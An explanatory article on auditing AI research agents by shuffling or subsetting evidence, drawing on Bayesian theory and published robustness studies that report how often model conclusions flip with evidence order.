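# Testing whether an AI agent's conclusions survive changes in the order and selection of evidence

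## How an agent turns evidence into a conclusion, and what the two tests change

An AI research agent takes a question, searches for documents, reads some of them and writes an answer. Agent synthesis means gathering several pieces of evidence and combining them into one conclusion, for example that a drug lowers blood pressure or that a policy had no effect. Two tests examine whether such a conclusion depends on the evidence itself or on how it reached the agent. In one, a tester presents the same evidence in a different order, and in the other, the tester supplies a different selection of evidence. The tester then checks whether the conclusion changed and whether it should have.

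Clinicians already use AI agents to synthesize evidence on a large scale. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 clinicians sent 271 million queries to OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. About a third of the physicians' queries concerned treatment and management. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* takes these figures from a study in *JAMA*. OpenEvidence provided the data for the study and employs three of its authors.

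Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compared OpenEvidence's answers with Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect the studies on a clinical question, judge their quality and write a short conclusion. On 268 questions, 50.8% of OpenEvidence's answers contained at least one statement that contradicted the review, although the service had access to the review. The figure is rough because one contradiction was enough to count an answer, a language model did the labelling, and the two doctors whose labels were used to validate the model's labels agreed with each other on only 69% of statements.

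The same researchers also tested agents that had to do the synthesis themselves, with the Cochrane reviews blocked. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines correctness with coverage, the best system in the original comparison scored 0.337, and a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411. The reviews' own conclusions score 0.95. The researchers read 20 agent logs closely and found mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 and in finding or choosing it in 6. These counts don't show whether the same agent would have reached a different conclusion if it had been given the same studies in another order.

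### From question to conclusion

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called its context. The model can draw only on its training and this context. The software usually picks each new piece of the output partly at random, so the same context can produce different answers on different runs.

A search agent is a language model in a loop with tools. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can only search the web, fetch a page or stop. After each action, the result goes into the context and the model chooses the next one. Commercial and open-source systems differ considerably in their details, but according to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), they increasingly share one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

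In an invented example of this cycle, an agent uses six studies to judge whether a treatment works. Each study's score is its log likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the study's result is if the treatment works than if it does not. The prior odds are even, meaning that before any study the treatment is as likely to work as not.

| Study | Log likelihood ratio | What the score means |
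|---|---|---|
| A | +1.6 | Result about 5 times more probable if the treatment works |
| B | +0.7 | About 2 times more probable if it works |
| C | +0.5 | About 1.6 times more probable if it works |
| D | −0.4 | About 1.5 times more probable if it does not work |
| E | −0.9 | About 2.5 times more probable if it does not work |
| F | −0.3 | About 1.3 times more probable if it does not work |

Three studies favour the treatment and three count against it, but the favourable ones are stronger, so the six together lean moderately towards the treatment. With real studies, somebody has to estimate the scores. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) use this scale in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* to measure how far each new experimental result moves the probability that a model states. Their unit is the deciban, and one unit of the natural logarithm is about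 4.3 decibans, so study A would score roughly 7 decibans.

The six studies form the evidence pool, which is the fixed set of documents available for a question, whether or not the agent reads them. On the open web, nobody can list the whole pool, and it changes from day to day, so experimenters usually build a closed one. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, generate closed pools of 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events. A model therefore cannot answer from memory, and the experimenters know in advance which answer each document supports.

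The selection of evidence begins with the pool of sources available to the agent. On the web, publishers and search indexes decide what that pool contains, and in an experiment the experimenter does. When Jung and colleagues blocked the Cochrane reviews, along with search results newer than the review in question, the score of every system they compared fell by between 0.020 and 0.172. But the blocked material in effect contained the answers, so the drop tells us more about copying than about how agents weigh evidence.

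Next, the agent writes a query and the search engine returns a ranked list of results. Each result normally has a title, an address and a short extract called a snippet. The engine sets both the order and the length of the list. The search tools in the Cochrane experiment, for example, return ten results unless the agent asks for more, so a study ranked tenth appears last and a study ranked eleventh is left out. If the engine ranks E, D and F above the rest and the agent looks only at the top three results, it misses the favourable half of the pool.

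Rank may also influence which results the agent picks from those it receives. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that human testers noticed early versions of the company's research agent consistently choosing pages optimized for search engines over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. Adding advice on source quality to the agent's instructions helped. The agent may have favored those pages because they ranked high or because they were designed to look relevant. Telling these explanations apart would require reordering the same list of results.

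The agent decides which documents to open and when to stop. If it encounters A and B first, it may settle on a favourable answer and never open E. Early documents also shape its later queries, so the agent partly chooses its own sample of documents. A document can have an effect even if the agent never opens it. Xiao and Yu log the snippets, the opened documents and the final answer separately, because even their nine-word snippets often reveal which answer a document supports.

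The model works from the text in its context, which can differ from the documents the agent opened. In the tools that Jung and colleagues built, a second, smaller model summarises each web page before the agent receives it, and the paper-search tool returns only the paragraphs relevant to the query. The summary or excerpt could leave out a weakness in study A's methods, though A would still count as read.

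The texts also have to be put in some order. Retrieval systems, interfaces and the schedulers that run an agent's tools set that order, not the end user, as Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) point out in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, an audit of models that handle both text and images. Schedulers affect the order because many agents run several searches in parallel and receive each result when it is ready. In *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed the same six documents in different orders and had the agent decide what to search for next after only two had arrived, so the order determined which two documents the agent had when it decided. In practice, a slow server could have the same effect.

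Long searches produce more text than a context can hold, so agents keep notes. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent splits the question among several subagents, each with its own context, and they return condensed findings. The lead agent cannot directly see what a subagent left out, so condensing the findings is another form of selection. Order also matters if the agent revises its notes as results arrive. Once the notes describe the treatment as promising, the agent may record study E as an exception, whereas it might have treated study A as the exception if E had come first. Ren and colleagues therefore compare agents that update their notes in order of arrival with agents that read all the documents received so far in one fixed order.

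Finally, the model writes the report. The report's conclusion is the verdict, direction or estimate it reaches, not the wording, so "the treatment probably works" and "on balance the evidence favours the treatment" are the same conclusion. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent then goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong.

### What each test changes

An order perturbation presents the same evidence in a different sequence. In the cleanest version, the tester skips the search and puts all six studies directly into the agent's context, once with A first and once with E first, changing nothing else. If the agent consistently concludes over repeated runs that the treatment works when A is first and that it does not when E is first, then position has acted as a presentation artefact, a feature of how evidence is shown that influences the conclusion without bearing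 on the question. Repeated runs are needed because a model can change its answer by chance on identical input.

A tester can also intervene earlier, by reordering the search results and letting the agent search and read as usual. This is closer to real use but harder to interpret, because a different study at the top may lead the agent to open different documents, write a different second query and stop at a different point. The change in order then becomes a change in selection. Xiao and Yu run both versions. In one, the agent searches and receives the same first page of results with two documents swapped. In the other, it gets the full text of all the evidence at the start and does no searching.

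A subset perturbation changes the evidence itself, by removing items, adding them or drawing a new sample from the pool, so an unchanged conclusion may be a mistake. Removing study A, for example, takes away the strongest support for the treatment, and it would need explaining if the agent's estimate stayed exactly the same. The tester therefore needs to decide before the run how far the conclusion should move.

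### Why correct citations are not enough

The more familiar way to audit a report is to check its citations by opening each source to see whether it supports the claim. This catches invented references and misread studies, including a misreading that an order test would miss because the agent misreads study D the same way every time. But a citation check covers only the documents the agent chose to cite.

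Suppose an agent opens only studies D, E and F and reports that the treatment probably does not work. The report describes the findings of all three accurately, and every citation is correct. Someone who checks only the report and its sources has no reason to suspect that A, B and C exist. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this its central criticism of existing evaluations of research agents: a report can faithfully summarise what the agent read and still point in a different direction from the available evidence.

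Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, add that the usual citation check skips claims that have no citation. In research reports, these claims often combine several documents and so are closest to the conclusion. The paper proposes checking claims against the wider literature instead. This check is stronger, but it is expensive and people find it hard. PhD-level specialists working in their own fields correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. After four rounds of reviewing evidence that AI agents submitted to challenge the existing labels, they judged 90.9% correctly. An order test requires much less expertise, because the tester can compare two conclusions without knowing which is true.

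There is some evidence that a system can cite its sources accurately and still give one-sided answers. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) tested public search and research systems on 303 questions, 168 of them on subjects of open debate. OpenAI's GPT-5 in its deep research mode had the most accurate citations, with 79.1% supporting the statement they were attached to. Yet 54.7% of its answers to the debate questions were one-sided, which the citation score does not measure. An answer counted as one-sided if it did not include statements both for and against. Newer models have since replaced these systems. Some of the questions were also slanted (one asked why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels), so the one-sidedness may be due as much to the wording of the question as to the choice of documents.

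An agent can also open all six studies, cite each one accurately, and still reach its verdict because of which study came first. Checking the sources would not reveal this error, because it lies in how the agent weighed the studies. It shows up only when someone reruns the agent with the studies in a different order.

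## When the order of evidence should not matter

We can reasonably expect the same conclusion from the six studies in any order. Under Bayesian conditionalization, the standard account of how evidence changes probabilities, after learning some evidence we should give a hypothesis the probability it previously had on the assumption that the evidence was true. Let H be the hypothesis that the treatment works. Learning the results of study A and then study E moves its probability to P(H | A and E), the probability of H given both results. Learning E first moves it to P(H | E and A), which is the same probability because "A and E" and "E and A" are the same statement.

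The scores from the example make the calculation short. Each new result multiplies the odds on H by its likelihood ratio, and on a logarithmic scale this becomes addition:

log odds = 0 + 1.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.3 = +1.2

The zero stands for even prior odds. Log odds of +1.2 correspond to odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of about 0.77. Six studies can come in 720 orders, and the sum is the same in all of them.

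The order does affect the probability along the way. After A, B and C, the probability that the treatment works is 0.94, while after D, E and F it is 0.17. Both orders give 0.77 once all six are included. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for estimating an unknown function from a few measurements. The Gaussian process became confident sooner when informative measurements came first, but it always ended in the same state, whereas the language model's final state could vary with the order.

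Adding the scores is correct only if the studies are independent once we know whether the treatment works, but order invariance holds even when they aren't. Suppose study B reused many of study A's patients, so that B adds 0.7 by itself but only 0.2 after A. Study A adds 1.6 by itself and 1.1 after B, so the total is 1.8 in either order. An agent can therefore be right to give a study less weight when it comes second, so an order test should compare the final conclusions rather than the weight given to each study along the way.

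### What exchangeability adds

An agent that receives the six studies in sequence learns their order as well as their results. If the order bears on the question, a good Bayesian would use it. Expecting the same conclusion in every order therefore requires assuming that the order carries no information about the question.

Bruno de Finetti studied this kind of assumption under the name exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable if every rearrangement of the results has the same probability. Suppose a doctor treats ten patients in turn and seven recover. If the patients are exchangeable, only the count of seven in ten matters. Conditionalization alone guarantees less: we reach the same conclusion whether we hear about the first patient or the tenth patient first. Seven recoveries followed by three failures can still mean something different from three failures followed by seven recoveries,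 for example to a doctor who suspects that the drug spoiled in storage.

Exchangeable observations can still be informative about each other. Suppose someone draws from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, and puts each ball back with another of the same colour. A red draw makes the next red draw more likely, yet red-red-blue, red-blue-red and blue-red-red each have a probability of 1/12. De Finetti proved that if an exchangeable sequence can continue forever, it is equivalent to independent draws at a fixed but unknown rate. In the medical example, each patient's outcome is evidence about the recovery rate, and the patient's place in the sequence adds no further information.

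The six studies differ in strength, so unlike the patients, they are not interchangeable. For their order not to matter, any given order must be just as probable if the treatment works as if it doesn't. A tester can ensure this by shuffling the studies at random. But the agent may not know about the shuffle, and since search results are usually ranked, it could reasonably take the first study to be the most relevant. In a fair test, the tester therefore tells the agent that the order is arbitrary.

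### Orders that carry information

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, call an order task-preserving if it keeps all the information that matters for the task. Their exceptions include chronology, chains of reasoning and tasks in which the first example changes the correct answer. In one control where the first example mattered, the model's predictions became much worse when the researchers removed information about position.

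A tester can freely shuffle reports of events if each report carries its own date. Without dates, the order may matter. For example, if three undated notices report that a regulator approved a drug, withdrew it and approved it again, their order is the only clue to the drug's current status.

A search ranking is harder to classify, because it is the search engine's estimate of relevance. An agent with limited time has some reason to concentrate on the top results. In a test with retrieved evidence, Chlon and colleagues therefore used only "banded" permutations, which are meant to respect the ranking. Still, a high rank suggests that a study is on topic and is usually poor evidence that the treatment works. A tester who wants the agent to know the rank can label each document with it before shuffling.

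Some texts refer to evidence by its position, with phrases such as "the second image" or "the study above". These references can be common enough to spoil a test. Paruchuri and colleagues screened two sets of questions about groups of images and excluded 52 of 70 questions from one set and 5 of 200 from the other because the question or its answer options mentioned an image's position. Without this screen, they would have counted many correct changes of answer as failures.

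The steps of a procedure also have to stay in order. Shuffling the lines of a proof or a treatment protocol changes its meaning, but a tester can still move the whole protocol to another place among the documents.

The order in which someone consults sources can change the evidence they provide. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine a pundit who gives a serious opinion if interviewed first but adopts wild views out of wounded pride if a rival goes first. The two orders produce different evidence, so different conclusions are appropriate. Reordering the results of a live search can have the same effect.

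### When the evidence is itself uncertain

Conditionalization assumes that we become certain of what we learn. But an agent that reads a vague summary may only become more confident that a trial was well run. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. If experience changes the probability of a statement W to x, then the new probability of any other statement H is

P(H | W) × x + P(H | not W) × (1 − x)

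using the old conditional probabilities. Critics objected that these updates can depend on order. In the simplest case, one source moves the probability of W to 0.8 and another moves it to 0.3. Whichever comes last decides the result.

An example with two statements shows where the disagreement lies. The probabilities come from a case of Jeffrey's that Wagner discusses in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. The medical labels are invented.

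| | Trial reported a benefit | Trial reported no benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial was well run | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Trial was badly run | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

One update sets the probability that the trial was well run to 0.5. The other sets the probability that it reported a benefit to 0.5. If the update about quality comes first, it lowers the probability of a reported benefit to 0.45, because well-run trials in this table report benefits less often. The update about the reported benefit then raises that probability back to 0.5. In the reverse order, the update about the reported benefit changes nothing, since the probability was already 0.5, and the update about quality then lowers it to 0.45.

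The reply is that the two sequences contain different evidence. One update in the first sequence raised the odds of a reported benefit by a factor of about 1.2, while the corresponding update in the second left the odds unchanged and so carried no evidence about the benefit. Wagner traces this point to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who explained to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a resulting probability reflects everything learned so far, not only the latest evidence.

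Hartry Field proposed in 1978 to describe an update by its strength instead of its result. The natural measure is the Bayes factor, the new odds divided by the old odds. *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (Wagner, 2002) argues that the same learning should have the same Bayes factors in either order, and that Jeffrey's updates then lead to the same final probabilities. *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (Lange, 2000) also defends Jeffrey's rule. According to *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell, 2019), Lange argues that swapping two updates that don't commute does not swap the experiences behind them.

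The reply has a limit, because the strength of an observation depends on what the observer already believes. *Bayes factors*, a blog post on Field's proposal, gives an example in which a single observation has a Bayes factor of 8 for one observer and about 0.44 for another, who believes that the lighting makes green things look blue. Repetition causes a similar problem. If every glance at the same object added a fixed amount of support for a claim about it, repeated glances would eventually produce near certainty. An agent would make this mistake if it read five news reports of study A and added 1.6 for each one.

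In *Bayes rules all*, Gyenis treats a Jeffrey update as ordinary conditionalization on evidence that is certain but not fully described. On this reading, the weight of each item may depend on what came before, as it did for the two studies with shared patients, but the same total evidence still leads to the same conclusion. The objection therefore does little to weaken an order test in which the agent receives identical documents both times.

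The order of evidence can change an agent's conclusion because of how the agent combines its sources. Suppose an agent starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each new source's estimate. If the sources estimate 0.8 and then 0.2, the agent moves to 0.65 and ends at 0.425. In the reverse order it ends at 0.575, because the later source counts for more.

Pettigrew and Weisberg show that multiplying the odds avoids this problem. Under a few conditions, including that both parties are equally competent and well informed, it is the only rule for combining two opinions that always makes Jeffrey's updates independent of order. Under this rule, someone who is 40% confident and reads a columnist who is 80% confident ends up at about 73%, compared with 60% from averaging the two. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, as was done for the six studies.

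### How much order sensitivity costs

Language models often break the norm. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which follows from exchangeability. If a model predicts a 70% chance of recovery for a future patient, its prediction should still average 70% after it fills in some missing patients with its own guesses. The models of the time violated this property. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that newer models also generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in their context, though models with suitable tools could already carry out complex updates.

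Igoe and colleagues tested the effect of order by placing the same piece of scientific evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral items. In four of the models, the evidence changed the model's stated probability more when it came first.

Training may make models less sensitive to the order of evidence. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses models' internal activity to estimate their beliefs. After fine-tuning, reordering the evidence had no significant effect on the average gap between the models' beliefs and the correct ones. However, this average could stay the same even if reordering moved beliefs closer to the correct ones on some questions and further away on others.

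If reordering the evidence leaves the task unchanged but changes a model's probabilities, the model is not an exact Bayesian. Chlon and colleagues accept this and ask how much worse its predictions become. They measure predictions by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. A prediction of 0.9 for the true outcome has a log loss of 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 has a log loss of 2.30. Their result uses the following quantities, shown for an invented model that reads the six studies in two orders.

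| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Z | The relevant information, without its order | The six studies |
| g | One task-preserving order | A first or E first |
| μ | How often each order occurs | Half the time each |
| b | The Bayesian probability of each outcome given Z | 0.77 works, 0.23 does not |
| qᵍ | The model's probability of each outcome after order g | 0.90 works if A is first, 0.60 if E is first |
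| q̄ | The average of qᵍ over the orders | 0.75 works, 0.25 does not |
| KL(b‖q) | The expected extra log loss from predicting with q instead of b: the sum of b × ln(b/q) over the outcomes | Calculated below |
| J | The expected extra log loss from using one order instead of the average | Calculated below |

The result is an equation:

average of KL(b‖qᵍ) over the orders = KL(b‖q̄) + J

It follows from splitting ln(b/qᵍ) into ln(b/q̄) + ln(q̄/qᵍ). The first part gives KL(b‖q̄), which is the same for every order. Averaging the second part gives J, the sum over the outcomes of b × (ln q̄ − average of ln qᵍ). J cannot be negative because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

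In the example, the extra loss with A first is

0.77 × ln(0.77/0.90) + 0.23 × ln(0.23/0.10) ≈ 0.071

With E first, the extra loss is about 0.065, so the average is 0.068. The averaged prediction of 0.75 is close to the correct 0.77, and its extra loss is only 0.001. J makes up the remaining 0.067. Almost all of this model's error comes from reading the studies in a single order, so averaging over several orders is a possible remedy.

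Two other invented models show how the terms can differ:

| Probability with A first / E first | Average extra loss | Loss of averaged prediction | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.068 | 0.001 | 0.067 |
| 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.000 |

The model in the last row is perfectly stable but makes by far the worst predictions. The model in the middle row isn't exactly Bayesian either, but its order sensitivity barely worsens its predictions. Chlon and colleagues also prove that a model with a small average loss can't change its predictions much when the order changes. For a yes-or-no question, the average squared difference between the probabilities from two randomly drawn orders is at most twice the average extra loss. An extra loss of 0.01 therefore limits the typical difference to about 14 percentage points.

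In their tests on real models, the harm from depending on order varied. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with the same eight worked examples in 16 orders. Averaging the predictions across orders reduced the log loss by only 0.0023, from 0.7235 to 0.7212, with no clear change in accuracy. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order.

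Reordering evidence had a larger effect. On 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 passages each, averaging predictions across orders reduced the loss per token (a word or part of a word) by 0.104 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This means a single order typically gave the correct text about 10% less probability per token than the average did for Qwen, and about 1% less for Llama. Both are small, older models that answered from the passages supplied, so the figures may not apply to current research agents.

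An agent's verdict can also be unstable when the extra log loss, J, is small. If the evidence is evenly balanced and a model gives 0.52 in one order and 0.48 in the other, J is only 0.0008, but an agent that reports the more probable answer will reverse its conclusion. The model that gives 0.90 and 0.60 concludes that the treatment works in both orders, although its J is more than 80 times as large.

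## Shuffling a fixed set of evidence

The simplest way to measure directly how often an agent's conclusion depends on the order of evidence is to skip the search and give the agent the whole evidence pool in several orders.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the documents. Collect the evidence for each question once, save the exact text and supply that text in every run.
2. Choose the unit to move, such as a passage, a whole document or a summary of one study.
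3. Remove the questions whose evidence carries meaning in its order, such as undated notices or texts that mention "the study above".
4. Draw the orders for each question before running anything, and use the same orders for every model.
5. Run the agent once per order, each time in a fresh context with the same instructions and settings.
6. Reduce each answer to its conclusion and compare the conclusions.

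Freezing the text isn't always enough to keep the evidence the same. If the six studies are slightly too long for the context and the software cuts off whatever comes last, the agent loses study F in one order and study A in another, so the shuffle also changes the selection. When a model's context was too short, *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) dropped the documents with the lowest search rank, a rule that does not depend on a document's position in the prompt.

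It matters whether the tester shuffles passages or whole documents, because splitting a document can change what its parts mean. Suppose the reports on studies A and B are each split into passages on methods, results and limitations. Shuffling the passages may put A's limitations directly after B's results, so that "in this trial" seems to refer to B. Shuffling whole documents avoids this. Paruchuri and colleagues tested both in their audit, using three to six passages in a plain list and two to six complete documents in a ranked list.

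Six documents have 720 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so testers nearly always use a sample. Paruchuri and colleagues drew six random orders for each question. In a trial on medical questions, three orders revealed most of the changes that six did.

The usual score is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the conclusion differs at least once across the versions tried:

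flip rate = questions with at least two different conclusions / all questions

A question counts as flipped even if the agent reaches the same conclusion in five of its six orders, so the flip rate rises with the number of orders. Suppose that in 90% of the 720 orders, an agent concludes that the treatment works. Its conclusions will differ between two random orders 18% of the time. With three orders, the chance of at least one disagreement is 27%, and with six it is 47%. Flip rates from different experiments are comparable only if the experiments used the same number of orders.

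### Which orders to try

Different rearrangements expose different weaknesses. Suppose a search engine returns the six studies in the order A, E, D, C, F, B. Two hypothetical agents each multiply every study's score by a weight that depends on its position, add up the results, and conclude that the treatment works if the total is positive. One agent favours early studies, with weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The other favours studies at both ends of the list, with weights of 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

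| Order | Agent that favours early studies | Agent that favours both ends |
|---|---|---|
| As returned: A E D C F B | +0.78 | +1.83 |
| Reversed: B F C D E A | +0.42 | +1.83 |
| Supporting studies first: A B C D E F | +2.12 | +1.23 |
| Opposing studies first: D E F A B C | −0.52 | +0.15 |
| Study A moved to third place: E D A C F B | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| Study A moved to last place: E D C F B A | −0.90 | +0.84 |

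Reversal takes only one extra run. Cao and colleagues included it because developers sometimes put the most relevant document last, next to the question. But reversal cannot reveal a preference for both ends of the list, because every study keeps its old weight. It also misses the other agent's bias in this example, because the studies at both ends of the list happen to be supporting ones, so the verdict stays the same.

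A harsher test compares the agent's estimate when all the supporting studies come first with its estimate when all the opposing studies come first. Grouping the studies by side makes small effects of position add up. The absolute difference between the two estimates is the ranking sensitivity, which is 2.64 for the agent that favours early studies and 1.08 for the other. The tester has to know which side each study supports. Search results are rarely sorted by side, so this comparison works better as a stress test than as an estimate of everyday error.

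Moving one study through every position can show how a bias varies with position. In the table, doing this reverses both agents' verdicts. However, the method needs one run per position, and the result is hard to interpret if the other studies also matter. When A moves from first to third place, E and D each move up one place. Both count against the treatment, so part of the change in the total comes from them. Filling the other places with neutral material solves this problem but makes the list less realistic.

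Random shuffles need no labels and no guess about the shape of the bias, so they are the natural choice for a general audit. But a small sample of orders can leave some studies untested in some positions. With six random orders of six studies, there is about a one in three chance that study E never comes first. A tester can avoid this by rotating the list, moving the first study to the end each time. Six rotations put every study in every position exactly once, although most studies keep the same neighbours.

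### How often answers change

Paruchuri and colleagues used random shuffles in their FACET-PROBE audit (June 2026). In May 2026, they ran more than 400,000 trials on 18 models that handle both text and images, using questions from 12 datasets. Six were closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and twelve were open-weight models, which anyone can download. They tested the order of five kinds of material: multiple-choice options, evidence passages, ranked documents, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images.

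The main comparison used HotpotQA and MuSiQue for evidence passages. Both are sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. It used HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG, whose questions involve facts spread over several news articles, for ranked documents. The flip rates were as follows.

| Model | Evidence passages | Ranked documents | Mean of all five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 8% | 13% |
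| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 33% | 26% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 40% | 27% | 31% |
| Twelve open-weight models | 34–72% | 19–41% | 31–62% |
| Mean of all 18 | 41% | 26% | 35% |

No model was stable in every order. The most stable, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer on an average of 13.4% of questions across the five kinds of order. The mean of 41% for evidence passages is less informative about commercial research agents, because two thirds of the models behind it are open-weight, some of them very small. The six closed models average about 25%. Small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference, because the 95% interval for a flip rate measured on 150 questions was about ±8 percentage points.

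More capable models generally flipped less. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between capability and mean flip rate was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that ranking the models by capability exactly reversed their ranking by flip rate. This figure probably overstates the link, because Paruchuri and colleagues measured capability and flips from the same answers, and several models belong to the same families. There were exceptions. On ranked documents, the open-weight InternVL3.5 8B flipped on 19% of questions, fewer than ChatGPT 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

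Some of these flips are not changes of conclusion. For passages and documents, Paruchuri and colleagues compared short answers as text after standardizing their format, so two names for the same person could count as a flip. The two Gemini models also changed some answers when given identical input repeatedly, so some of their flips would have occurred without any reordering. But six orders don't cover every possible order when a question has more than three documents, and testing more orders could have increased the number of flips but not reduced it.

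Accuracy varied less than the flip rates might suggest. Across 26 combinations of Gemini model, kind of order and dataset, a single order gave 62.9% accuracy. Always using the most favourable of the six orders would have raised this to 67.4%, and always using the least favourable would have lowered it to 58.0%. Average accuracy hides much of the instability, because changes in opposite directions cancel out and switches between two wrong answers do not affect it.

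A year earlier, Cao and colleagues at Bloomberg and the University of Michigan had reached a more reassuring result. They took 500 real Google searches from Natural Questions and 500 questions each from HotpotQA and ASQA, whose answers draw on several sources. For each question, they retrieved between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages and gave them to eleven models in search order, in reverse and in a random order. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All eleven have since been replaced by newer models.

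Another language model marked every answer right (1) or wrong (0). For one question and one number of passages, the order robustness score is

1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the marks across the three orders)

Every model averaged above 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini averaged above 90%. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers need not worry much about the order of retrieved documents, except perhaps where errors are very costly. This is somewhat generous, since at a score of 80%, the answer changed between right and wrong in about a fifth of cases. Unlike in the later audit, larger models were more accurate but not consistently more robust to order.

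### Tests that found almost no effect

Reordering the evidence made almost no difference in a few experiments from 2026. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read a question, a draft answer and five retrieved passages, and decide whether to keep the draft or have it revised. Reversing or shuffling the passages changed accuracy on 25,870 questions by at most 0.18 percentage points, less than the difference of up to 0.43 points between two training runs of the unchanged model.

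This is weak evidence that order does not matter. The researchers retrained the model for each arrangement, so it could adapt, and they did so only once per arrangement. The model also only had to choose between the same two answers in every arrangement. Hiding all the passages lowered its accuracy by only about 1 point, so their order could make little difference.

Paruchuri and colleagues found clearer null results in two side experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In one, the models chose a software tool from a list of descriptions. When the request clearly pointed to one tool, reordering the list never changed the choice in 1,200 trials. On a harder set of requests, the choice changed for 52% of them with one model and 55% with the other. In the other experiment, the researchers reordered the worked examples that came before a problem. The flip rate was at most 0.5% for school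 mathematics, where each problem has one correct answer, and between 32% and 54% for programming, where many solutions are acceptable.

Order also has little effect on simple lookup. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) placed two facts at random positions among unrelated ones and asked a question that required both, such as which smartwatch came from a company based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every text length tested. The study did not compare different orders of the same text, but with so few errors, the positions of the two facts cannot have mattered much.

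### Moving one result through a list of ten

Flip rates do not show which positions have more influence. Igoe and colleagues examined this in October 2026 by moving one result between four positions in a list of ten. Their models judge biological hypotheses, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The result they moved was highly relevant and supported the hypothesis. The other nine were neutral and stayed in the same order.

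The outcome is the difference between the model's stated belief when the key result comes first and its average belief when it comes later. Igoe and colleagues measured this difference in decibans on 768 hypotheses from three areas of biology. A positive number means the result had more influence when it came first.

| Model | Effect of first place (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
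| Qwen3, without written reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, without written reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, with written reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

The Ibis0 models are versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 that the researchers trained to estimate such probabilities. The classifier outputs a number directly instead of writing one as text. It made the best predictions of all the models tested but also had the largest position effect, so a model that forecasts accurately can still be sensitive to the order of the evidence.

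These average effects are small. One deciban moves a probability of 50% to about 56%, and the 0.27 decibans for Claude Opus 5 would move it by less than 2 percentage points. Study F, the weakest of the six in the example, is worth about 1.3 decibans, more than the largest effect in the table.

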